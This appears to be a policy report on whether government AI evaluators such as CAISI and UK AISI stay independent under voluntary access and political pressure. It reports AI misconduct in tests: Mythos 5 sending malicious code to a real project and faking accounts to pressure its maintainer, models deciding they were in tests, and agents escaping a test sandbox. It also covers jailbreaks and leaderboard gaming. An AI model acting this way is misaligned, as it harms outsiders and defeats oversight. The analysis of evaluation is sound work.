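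A more basic problem is that all these surveys record what scientists believe happened to decisions or to their work. Unlike the Gujarat experiment, none of them compares an agency's finding with a second measurement.

The studies of European regulators by Gilardi and Maggetti and by Hanretty and Koop reached different answers on how much legal protection helps. Both measured how freely an agency could act, but neither tested whether the freer agencies reported more accurately, which is the purpose of a testing body's independence.

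### What carries over to AI evaluators

Researchers have not yet measured whether dependence on developers changes what AI evaluators report. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (November 2026) still leaves to future research the question of when and how evaluators can be swayed.

The nearest thing to a test is a simulation in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026), in which language models played AI developers and other organisations. In one version, the evaluator charged developers a fee for each submission, counted only their best result and gave paying developers early information about the scoring. In both paired runs, published scores moved slightly further from how well the models served their users. Two runs are very few, and the rules practically guaranteed some inflation, since the best of ten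 noisy scores is normally higher than a single one.

Singh and colleagues, cited by Dave and colleagues, documented that Meta privately tested 27 variants of its models on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, before releasing Llama 4. Their simulations suggest that testing 20 variants raises the expected best score by about 50 points. A developer that decides which results count can improve its score without influencing the evaluator, much as a drug company can make a drug look better by leaving a bad trial unpublished.

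A public AI tester already has one of Gujarat's four changes, because the state pays the tester's staff whatever they find. But a developer can refuse the tester access next time, just as a factory under Gujarat's old system could drop its auditor. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers also decide what form the access takes. For private auditors, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) says that separating pay from results is not enough if an auditor thinks continued access depends on favourable findings.

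The evidence from New York's garages supports that worry, since they tried to keep their customers even though their fee was fixed. The comparison is imperfect because a garage that lost a customer lost money, while a government evaluator that loses a developer's cooperation keeps its budget, at least for a time, but loses the chance to do its job. With so few frontier developers, each refusal would also remove a large part of the evaluator's work. On the other hand, a government institute has a reputation to protect, and Duflo and colleagues think reputation restrains auditors more in markets with few auditors, though not reliably. It is not known which of these effects is stronger.

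Such an effect would be harder to detect in AI evaluations than it was in Gujarat, because most have no legal limit below which suspicious results could cluster. Researchers would need a second measurement or good records of the terms under which the first was made. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a checklist on which evaluators would disclose their ties to the developer, what they were not allowed to examine and whether they had enough time. With such records, researchers could compare findings made under different terms. A second team could also repeat a random sample of the tests on open-weight models, but would need the developer's permission to do so on an unreleased closed model.

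## What has happened to the United States government's AI testing centre?

The US government's AI testing centre has had three names in three years, and during 2026 the White House took over much of the Commerce Department's control of it. President Donald Trump gave other agencies the lead in testing the most capable models, and officials reportedly told the centre to stop publishing evaluations. There is no public evidence that anyone altered or stopped an evaluation because a company disliked it. Several of the main events are known only from anonymous sources.

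| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | The Commerce Department founds the AI Safety Institute | Public record |
| June 2025 | The commerce secretary renames it CAISI | Public record |
| 30 September 2025 | CAISI publishes its first evaluation of DeepSeek | Published report |
| 20 to 23 April 2026 | Collin Burns starts as director and leaves | Unnamed sources; the department's account differs |
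| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 | Published order |
| 9 June 2026 | News of an order to pause public reports | Unnamed sources |
| 20 July 2026 | Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigns | Department spokesperson |
| 23 July 2026 | CAISI and UK AISI publish an assessment of Kimi K3 | Published report |
| 3 August 2026 | The White House completes a voluntary testing framework | Announcement; text unpublished |
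| By 12 October 2026 | CAISI becomes CAISSI | Public record |
| 12 October 2026 | News of a plan to move three officials to the White House | Unnamed officials |

### The new mission of 2025

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute, he said, "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (quoted in Mitchell (2026), *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). If he meant the institute's own standards, they had not limited anyone who objected to them, because companies had joined its tests voluntarily.

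The institute had set up a taskforce with defence, energy and intelligence agencies to test AI for national security risks, and the taskforce kept expanding under the institute's new name, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. The larger change came in July 2025, when Trump's AI Action Plan directed the centre to study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points, and to publish evaluations "as appropriate".

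### The DeepSeek evaluations

CAISI's first report under the plan compared three models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* gives the main results:

- On software and cyber tasks, the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
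- One American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance.
- Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as those on American frontier models to obey malicious instructions meant to divert them from the user's task.
- When testers used a common "jailbreak", a technique for getting round a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of openly malicious requests. The American models answered 8 percent.
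- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives.

In the spring of 2026, the centre evaluated a newer model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026). It used a method borrowed from the statistics of school exams, which gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ. The model's probability of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. The centre rescales ability so that a lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore have odds of about 14 to 1, or a 93 percent chance of success.

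By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was level with American models only about two months old. The disagreement came largely from the choice of tests. V4 Pro roughly matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in science and slightly beat it in mathematics, but fell well behind in cyber tasks and abstract reasoning. CAISI gave five subjects equal weight, and more weight on mathematics would have shortened the lag. The centre had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick tests because DeepSeek failed them, but no rule can determine the right mix of subjects.

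### Did the evaluations serve policy against China?

The evaluations can be criticised for serving American policy against China. The administration chose the subject, and Lutnick used the first report to declare that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". His statement appeared in NIST's announcement, although federal regulations commit NIST to impartiality towards commercial products. The test of political narratives was also one-sided, because it looked for the Chinese government's talking points but not the American government's.

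The measurements themselves look sound. CAISI published several results that were favourable to Chinese models. It found V4 Pro cheaper than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks. In December 2025 it reported that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, agreed with about 26 percent of Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7 percent in English. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of the publicly available hijacking attacks worked on that model.

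CAISI found GLM-5.2 about as good at cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about four months earlier. UK AISI, which works for a different government, put the lag at four to seven months. If CAISI had been exaggerating the American lead, its figure should have been larger than the British one. Outsiders with enough computing power can also rerun the public benchmarks, though not the private ones, on these open-weight models. Policy determined which country's models the centre reported on and how a politician presented the results, but there is no sign that it changed the scores.

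### Burns and Fall

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead the centre, then dropped him within days. A department official told Mitchell that the department had "decided to move in a different direction". By this account, the department picked Chris Fall, a former head of the Energy Department's Office of Science, while Burns was still in the hiring process.

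Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes a different account from the Washington Post's unnamed sources. In their account, Burns started on Monday and the White House pushed him out on Thursday because officials were worried about his past employment at Anthropic. The company was then in a bitter dispute with the administration. It had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restriction, and the defence secretary had declared it a risk to the military's supply chain.

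The accounts differ on who made the decision and on whether Burns had begun the job. The second account is more convincing, mainly because the Post's sources explained why the department changed its mind and the department did not. Neither account mentions a worry about conflicts of interest, though one would have been legitimate, since the centre tests Anthropic's models. The centre also already employed Paul Christiano, who had led work on model alignment at OpenAI, as its head of AI safety. If the Post's sources were right, Burns lost the job because the government was angry with a company, which is almost the reverse of Allen Astin's case in 1953.

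Fall resigned three months later. A Commerce official told Axios that his appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department would name a successor within weeks. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head of the centre. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, later wrote that public reporting showed the White House had ousted both Fall and Burns, but elsewhere in the same letter he said that Fall had resigned. The evidence that Burns was ousted is much stronger than the evidence that Fall was. By 8 November the centre still had no permanent director.

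### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity that gave the lead in testing to other parts of the government. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not name CAISI. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to do two things:

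- Develop a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
- Design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

These agencies had to consult the Commerce Department through NIST's director. NIST was in charge of encryption standards when one of them included the NSA's suspect random-number method, but under the new order it only advises. The agencies may share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order has no provision for informing the public.

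The order also rules out using its testing provisions to create a compulsory licence for new models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that developers could decline to take part and that the order provides no new money. CISA was poorly placed to take on more work because the administration had cut its staff by a third, according to the Brennan Center.

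Companies did influence the order. An earlier draft asked developers to submit models up to 90 days before public release. Industry representatives argued that this would delay their products, and the signed version cut the period to 30 days, as EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reports. This is the clearest case of industry pressure in the centre's recent history. The change limited the time any government tester would have with a model, but it did not concern a particular finding.

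### What did the centre stop publishing?

A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including White House national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the order. The centre was to go on testing models internally. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises the story, which relied on unnamed sources. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the pause, but said many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

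The centre nevertheless published assessments that summer. Its report on GLM-5.2 is dated 8 July but gives the company's market value on 17 July, so it must have come out at least five weeks after the reported instruction. On 23 July the American and British testers released their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), about another Moonshot model. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company's network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying.

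NIST's list of the centre's publications also includes an entry on GLM-5.3, a Chinese model released on 14 August, and incident-handling guidance issued under the name CAISSI. The Associated Press was therefore too sweeping when it reported in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research" (carried by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026).

The instruction is not public, so it is unclear whether officials paused all reports and then made an exception for Chinese models in July, or meant to pause only reports on American companies' models from the start. A pause limited to American companies' models would be hard to detect from outside, because CAISI's main public evaluations before June were also of Chinese models, and its early agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic did not provide for publishing test results.

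American models still appear in the centre's publications. The GLM-5.2 report gives scores for several for comparison. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can get in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57.2 percent, GPT-5.5 scored 40.7 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent. But readers cannot tell from the report whether the centre found anything wrong with the American models before their release.

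CAISI also stopped publishing results on Chinese censorship. Its reports of September and December 2025 included them, but its V4 Pro evaluation of 1 May did not, nor did its later reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. The instruction reported in June cannot explain the omission in May. It is not known whether the centre stopped running these tests or ran them without publishing the results.

### Security and coordination

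The Journal reported that the pause came as officials grew more worried that people could use advanced models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. This is a good reason to withhold the details of an attack that a model devised, but a weaker reason to withhold scores. Officials evidently did not apply it consistently, since the centre later published the exploit scores of the strongest American models in July. It also announced that GLM-5.2 never refused to help develop an exploit in its tests. A criminal would probably find that more useful than a similar finding about a closed model, because the developer of an open-weight model cannot cut off a user who runs it privately.

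An unnamed White House official later said the centre's leaders were moved because of poor coordination. *Transparency concerns plague AI assessment work in US* (Whitford, 2026) also described an apparent lack of coordination between civilian and intelligence agencies. But some officials thought the executive order had made coordination worse by giving a new group work that CAISI was already doing. *Inside the White House's AI power center* (Axios, 2026) also reported a clash between Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, both of whom had gained authority from the order.

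### The letters from Congress

Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to the administration on 30 June asking it to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He addressed the letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, but not to Lutnick, whose department runs the centre. He argued that publishing the findings helps American developers and warns businesses away from unsafe Chinese models.

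Khanna wrote to Lutnick on 13 August to ask why officials had removed the centre's leaders, blocked its reports and taken down information about its agreements with companies (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He also asked whether the centre would test future Chinese models for propaganda, and requested answers by 1 September.

A senator from the president's party and a leading Democrat both objected to the secrecy. But their arguments were mostly about competition with China, and neither suggested that officials were protecting an American company from a bad result.

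### An unpublished framework and a move to the White House

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the voluntary framework. It did not release the document, the measures it would use or a starting date, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). Reuters has since reported that the centre has a role in the framework. Without the text, outsiders cannot check how large that role is or whether the testers may publish anything.

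In September Trump asked leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor them. His order of 29 September on the term "super intelligence" led to a second renaming of the centre, which had become CAISSI by 12 October. NIST's general web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), had its new title by 30 September. Unlike the first renaming, the second came with no complaint about the centre's work.

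The reported move to the White House matters more than the new name. According to the October story by the news site The Information, the three senior officials due to move would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters, relaying the story, adds that six months earlier Lutnick had invited the two men to manage the centre jointly with him. The invitation would have come around April, when Burns lost the job, which makes White House involvement in his removal more plausible. It may also explain why Budd wrote to Kratsios and Cairncross.

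The Associated Press described a looser arrangement on 8 November. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. The administration has not published an order for either a formal transfer or an informal reporting line. Supporters say being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Critics fear that officials could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry, but the Associated Press gave no example of this.

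The centre had little influence from where it was. In June the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, forcing the company to suspend access to them. CAISI appears to have tested the model in question only days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly briefed officials on the model's capabilities. Yet Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* concludes that the tests had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and several business leaders.

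### How much money does the centre have?

Published figures for the centre's budget range from $10 million to $100 million, mostly because they describe different things:

| Figure | What it is |
|---|---|
| $10 million | The yearly appropriation from Congress |
| About $15 million | Funds for 2026, counting half of a $10 million loan spread over two years |
| $20 million | The most that a House bill could authorise under a committee's ceiling |
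| $100 million | The amount proposed in a draft bill |

The centre has only the first two amounts. The Associated Press put its budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer reported that the British institute had almost six times as much as the centre. The comparisons differ because only Transformer counted the loan, and both imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million.

The shortage began before the disputes of 2026, so unlike the back-pain agency's cut, it is not a punishment for a finding. It still limits what the centre can find. Transformer noted that Anthropic and OpenAI credited UK AISI with discovering several weaknesses in their recent models and CAISI with none, though some of CAISI's discoveries may have stayed confidential. UK AISI had more than three times as many staff.

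### Who put pressure on the centre?

Most of the pressure came from politicians and officials. By the best available accounts, people in the White House removed a director, told the centre to pause its reports and brought its senior staff closer to them. The president's published order gave other agencies the lead in testing. Several of these people had aims that explain their actions without pressure from industry, such as punishing Anthropic, competing with China and keeping knowledge of cyber weapons secret.

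AI companies seem mostly to have wanted a stronger centre. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more support in early June, about a week before the news of the pause, and Whitford found that technology companies were worried about the government's secrecy. Self-interest could explain this, since a developer might well prefer a small, familiar civilian laboratory that cannot give it orders over the NSA or a regulator with binding powers. Many industries defended the Bureau of Standards' work in 1933 for similar reasons. But a company that wanted the centre to stop reporting on it would be very unlikely to have asked Congress to give the centre more money.

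One unexplained event might be evidence to the contrary. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department signed agreements in May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Later that month, the department removed the details from its website. A company or the White House could have asked for the removal, but nobody has produced evidence of either.

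The lack of a known case of suppression is also less reassuring for AI models than it would be for a battery additive. Jess Ritchie had to challenge the Bureau in public because it had already published its findings. If CAISI found a serious fault in an unreleased American model, the result would stay confidential unless officials chose to publish it. A developer that objected could make its case privately to the people who now oversee the centre, and outsiders would see only that no report had appeared.

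## What can an AI evaluator find and publish when access is voluntary?

A government evaluator that needs a company's permission to test its models can still find serious faults and publish some of them. On 4 August 2026, UK AISI reported that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had tried to slip malicious code into a real software project during a test. Four weeks later, Anthropic released the next version, Mythos 5.1, without giving it to the institute first. Nobody has shown that the report was the reason, but no law would have stopped Anthropic from withholding the model because of it.

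### What a developer controls

A developer that agrees to testing still decides much of what the testers can learn, beginning with which version of the model they get. Developers keep training a model after outsiders first see it, and each saved version, or checkpoint, can behave differently. In spring 2026, UK AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on two "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks for practising attacks. The first checkpoint completed one of them. According to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, a newer checkpoint completed both, succeeding in 6 of 10 attempts on the first range and 3 of 10 on the second. These results came only a month after the model's launch, so an accurate report on the first checkpoint was soon out of date.

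The developer also controls how long testers have the model and how much they can use it. A model that fails a task at first may succeed if it can keep working. The AI Security Institute let Mythos Preview process up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes, and found that its performance was still improving at that limit. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's later warning that lower-budget tests can underestimate a model, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A developer could therefore limit what testers find by restricting how much they use the model, even if it gives them plenty of time.

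The developer's third choice is whether to give testers the model with its safeguards, without them, or both ways. Testers need the model without safeguards to learn what it can do, and with safeguards to learn whether a criminal could still get it to do those things. If they get only the version with safeguards, they may conclude that the model can't do something when it is only refusing to.

Many models also write out their reasoning before they act, and a developer can show testers all of that reasoning, a summary or none of it. The reasoning can reveal why a model did something, including whether it thought the situation was a test.

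Finally, the developer may ask to comment on the report before publication, or even to approve it, as the Ethyl Corporation did in its contract with the Bureau of Mines.

Developers have good reasons to limit some kinds of access. If a tester holds a copy of a model's files, thieves could steal them and use the model for dangerous purposes without its safeguards. RUSI (2026), a British defence research institute, held workshops to match the types of access to closed models with the risks of each. But the same limits could help a developer hide a fault, and an outsider may be unable to tell which motive the developer has.

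### The American agreements

The US institute signed its first agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The agreements gave it access to major new models before and after release, and provided for joint research and feedback on safety improvements. When the centre added three more developers in May 2026, the two older agreements continued in updated form, a spokesperson told Axios.

The government has published summaries of these agreements but not their full terms. The most informative is NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The news article *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* noted that the administration also had not disclosed what controls it would impose on a model that tested badly.

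| Term | What is public | What is not public |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Testers can examine models before release | Whether they get the final version or only an earlier one |
| Time | Testing can take place before and after release | Any guaranteed number of days |
| Safeguards | Developers "frequently" supply models with safeguards reduced or removed | Whether they have to |
| Reasoning | Nothing | Whether testers can read all of it |
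| Report | Findings can lead to voluntary improvements | Whether a developer can comment on, delay or block a report |

The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, with evaluators from other parts of the government. Evaluators can then use secret knowledge to test for weapons risks, but the results are less likely to reach the public.

By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but the public has seen reports on only a few. In one of these, published in November 2024, the American and British institutes reported that publicly known jailbreaks in most cases got round the built-in safeguards of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Voluntary access therefore did not prevent the institutes from publishing an unflattering result about a named American model. Since the reported pause of June 2026, outsiders cannot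 tell whether the centre is silent about a model because of that instruction, because of an agreement with the developer or because it has nothing to report.

### UK AISI's legal position and staff

UK AISI is part of a ministry, so ministers can change its remit or its leaders without a vote in Parliament. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that giving it power to demand models would take new legislation. In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would get binding regulatory functions, and the minister described it as "committed to rigorous, scientific research", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

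eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the UK minister for AI, defended voluntary testing in August 2026 but declined to rule out a law. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked him in a letter whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She cited an incident in July in which OpenAI's agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The European Union, by contrast, has a legal power to demand access.

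The government funds the institute, so no developer can cut its budget. But its staff have ties to industry and politics. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to work at OpenAI and is also the prime minister's AI adviser. In September 2025 the government appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, as interim director. According to Transformer, such connections help explain why the institute has more influence across government than its American counterpart. They could also make it more cautious, because someone who advises the prime minister knows which findings would be politically awkward. There is no public sign that this has changed a result.

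Moves from government to industry are also a risk. In her letter, Onwurah also objected to Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, taking a role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public research funding agency. She called this "a clear conflict of interest". ARIA does not test frontier models, but AI companies could also hire UK AISI's specialists, and the private sector pays more than the institute does.

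### What the institute finds in private

Much of UK AISI's work reaches the public only through developers. The institute's department says its pre-deployment tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities. Developers mention some of these in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Because the developer decides how to describe each fault, readers may not learn how serious it was or whether the repair worked.

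The private findings still do some good. When UK AISI published *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* in 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI released their own accounts of the collaboration. Anthropic said it had restructured part of its safeguards after government testers found a way round them. A regulator with the power to fine Anthropic might have learned less, because the company would have had a reason to show it as little as possible.

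UK AISI also publishes results itself. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* mostly describes progress across many models. For instance, it found that models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40 percent of the time, up from less than 5 percent in late 2023. Such a trend informs the public and gives no single company much reason to complain. The old Bureau of Standards similarly avoided conflict with manufacturers by leaving out brand names.

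But UK AISI does name models in other reports. It concluded from its tests of Mythos Preview that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once it had access to them. It added that its test ranges were easier targets than real networks. The finding may not have hurt Anthropic, since a company selling a model for cybersecurity could welcome a government's confirmation that the model is powerful.

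### The Mythos 5 finding

The August 2026 report was less flattering. UK AISI had run 122 attempts at two cyber challenges between 25 and 28 July, using seven models, some of them with internet access. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the attempts. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

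According to figures in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 misbehaved in nine of its 43 attempts (21 percent) to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and as far as AISI knows, nobody was harmed.

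The 21 percent is a poor guide to how the model behaves for ordinary customers, because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and both companies' protective filters were off. Removing the filters let the testers see what the model would attempt without them, which was their aim.

The case is good evidence that UK AISI will publish bad news about a developer it depends on. It is weaker evidence about ordinary test results, because a worrying result that never left the laboratory would be much easier to withhold. This incident involved people outside the government. The technology blogger Willison (2026) wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked other companies". That would have been hard to keep quiet, and the institute also had its own conduct to explain.

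On 23 October the institute and Anthropic published separate investigations into why the model behaved as it did. UK AISI (2026) said it wanted to learn how failures of "alignment", meaning a model's tendency to act as intended and respect its limits, had contributed. Its researchers recreated the original test in simulation, read the model's reasoning and asked it what it was permitted to do. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

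Deep access is becoming more valuable because AI models increasingly detect when they are being tested. As with Volkswagen's diesels, a tester who sees only a model's behaviour cannot easily tell whether it always behaves well or does so only when it detects a test. Reading the model's reasoning helps, but Järviniemi and colleagues' results suggest that this is not enough, because the justifications a model writes can be wrong. Testers also need time to change the test conditions and run the test again.

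### Late and refused access

The best-known case of late access before 2026 involved Google. TIME reported in August 2025 that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March and given it to UK AISI only afterwards. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking a promise it had made at a summit in Seoul. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the institute. It gave the institute its next major model, Gemini 3, before release.

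Other cases may never have become public. In January 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute their latest models in advance. Narayan answered that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Withholding this information spares developers embarrassment and may help the institute obtain access, but it also lets a developer refuse access, usually without harming its reputation.

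The Financial Times reported in September that Mythos 5.1 was the first Anthropic model to bypass the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic had written that the model was "only available to a set of US organisations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access quickly (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). The Cabinet Office said that the institute still worked closely with the company. People there and elsewhere in the government were privately concerned (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Some in Britain feared that the US government would become the only reviewer (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*).

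Several facts suggest that Anthropic left the institute out because of the US government, rather than to punish it for the August report. The limit covered every organisation outside the United States, and Washington had put export controls on the previous generation of the model that summer. Anthropic also published its investigation of Mythos 5 alongside the institute's in October, which would have been odd if the two were in dispute. The timing does fit retaliation, and IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) notes that the company gave no reason for the exclusion, but it doesn't link the decision to the institute's findings.

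The US government was more clearly responsible for a second refusal later in September. On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from UK AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Kelly, who relayed the story, said the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said that these were American companies and that this had been "our policy with every new frontier model". Neither company answered Kelly's questions.

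The official's explanation is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, in the week of its release. American testers may have finished testing Astra by then. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that the June executive order gives Washington the first look, and this offers some support for the policy.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) also reported the withdrawal, again without comment from the companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports, so the actual interruption may have been longer. By 11 October the three models had been out for 19 days. If the companies had complied with the request, the institute had already lost its chance to test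 the models before release.

The US government can therefore put pressure on UK AISI, although it neither funds the institute nor appoints its staff. Even if Britain protected the institute's budget and director by law, the US government could still ask the developers to withhold their models.

### When does a developer gain by taking part?

Voluntary access can limit what a tester publishes. Suppose a developer gains 10 from being tested, perhaps because customers trust it more, and loses 40 if the tester publishes an adverse finding. If the chance of that is *p*, the developer expects 10 − 40*p* from taking part and nothing from refusing, so it will take part only while *p* is below 25 percent.

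Now suppose that the developer loses 10 by refusing, because a large customer objects. It then takes part if 10 − 40*p* is greater than −10, which means *p* must be below 20/40, or 50 percent. This is twice the risk of bad publicity that it would accept without that loss.

The tester can get the same result without any penalty by publishing only half of its adverse findings. If it has a 50 percent chance of finding a serious fault, it then has only a 25 percent chance of publishing one. So a tester that wants to keep its access has a reason to withhold findings from the public, even if nobody asks it to. It could also look less hard for faults, but that would be worse, because the developer can at least repair faults that the tester finds and doesn't publish.

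The developer can also choose which models to submit. Suppose it has ten models, eight with a 10 percent chance of an adverse published finding and two with a 60 percent chance. If it submitted all ten, the expected number of adverse findings would be two, with 0.8 from the first group and 1.2 from the second. A developer that can guess which models are risky submits only the eight, and the expected number drops to 0.8. With the penalty of 10, it still withholds the other two, because 60 percent is above the limit. The penalty would have to exceed 14 for the developer to submit them.

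These numbers are invented, and the example leaves out some of the strongest reasons to take part. One is having faults found privately. If that is worth another 6 to the developer, the limit rises from 25 to 40 percent with no penalty. A fault that nobody finds before release may also cause an accident that costs far more than 40.

Developers also have a reputational reason to submit their models. If a developer is known to have refused a test, people may suspect it has something to hide. A developer with a fairly good model would then submit it to avoid suspicion, making the remaining refusals look worse. In theory, this continues until only the developers of the worst models refuse. But it works only if the public hears about refusals and the refusals have no innocent explanation. The British government does not routinely disclose which models it has received, and in September 2026 the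 American restrictions gave both companies an innocent explanation.

### Face recognition tests at NIST

In the neighbouring field of face recognition, NIST has for years published unfavourable results under developers' names, even though participation is voluntary. Any developer can submit an algorithm for testing free of charge. NIST runs it on its own computers, using photographs that the developers don't have, and publishes its accuracy. The developer decides whether to submit and which version to send, and NIST controls almost everything after that.

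In December 2019 Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of NIST published a study of how the accuracy of face recognition software varied with race, sex and age. They tested 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. When comparing one photograph with another, the software sometimes wrongly decided that both showed the same person. These false positives were often 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, depending on the algorithm. Some algorithms from Asian developers showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, so the gap was not inevitable.

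Amazon was not in the study, although it sold its face recognition service, Rekognition, to American police. The company had said earlier that year that NIST could not download Rekognition, a cloud service, and test it the way customers used it. This was a real difficulty, but Amazon could probably have overcome it, since Microsoft also sold face recognition through its cloud and did submit an algorithm. Amazon kept selling Rekognition to police until June 2020, when it suspended those sales during the protests over George Floyd's murder.

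Outsiders could still examine Amazon's service, because it was on sale. Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini reported in January 2019 that it misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women 31 percent of the time. Amazon correctly objected that guessing a person's sex is a different task from recognising a face. A NIST test could have established the service's error rate on the task police used it for.

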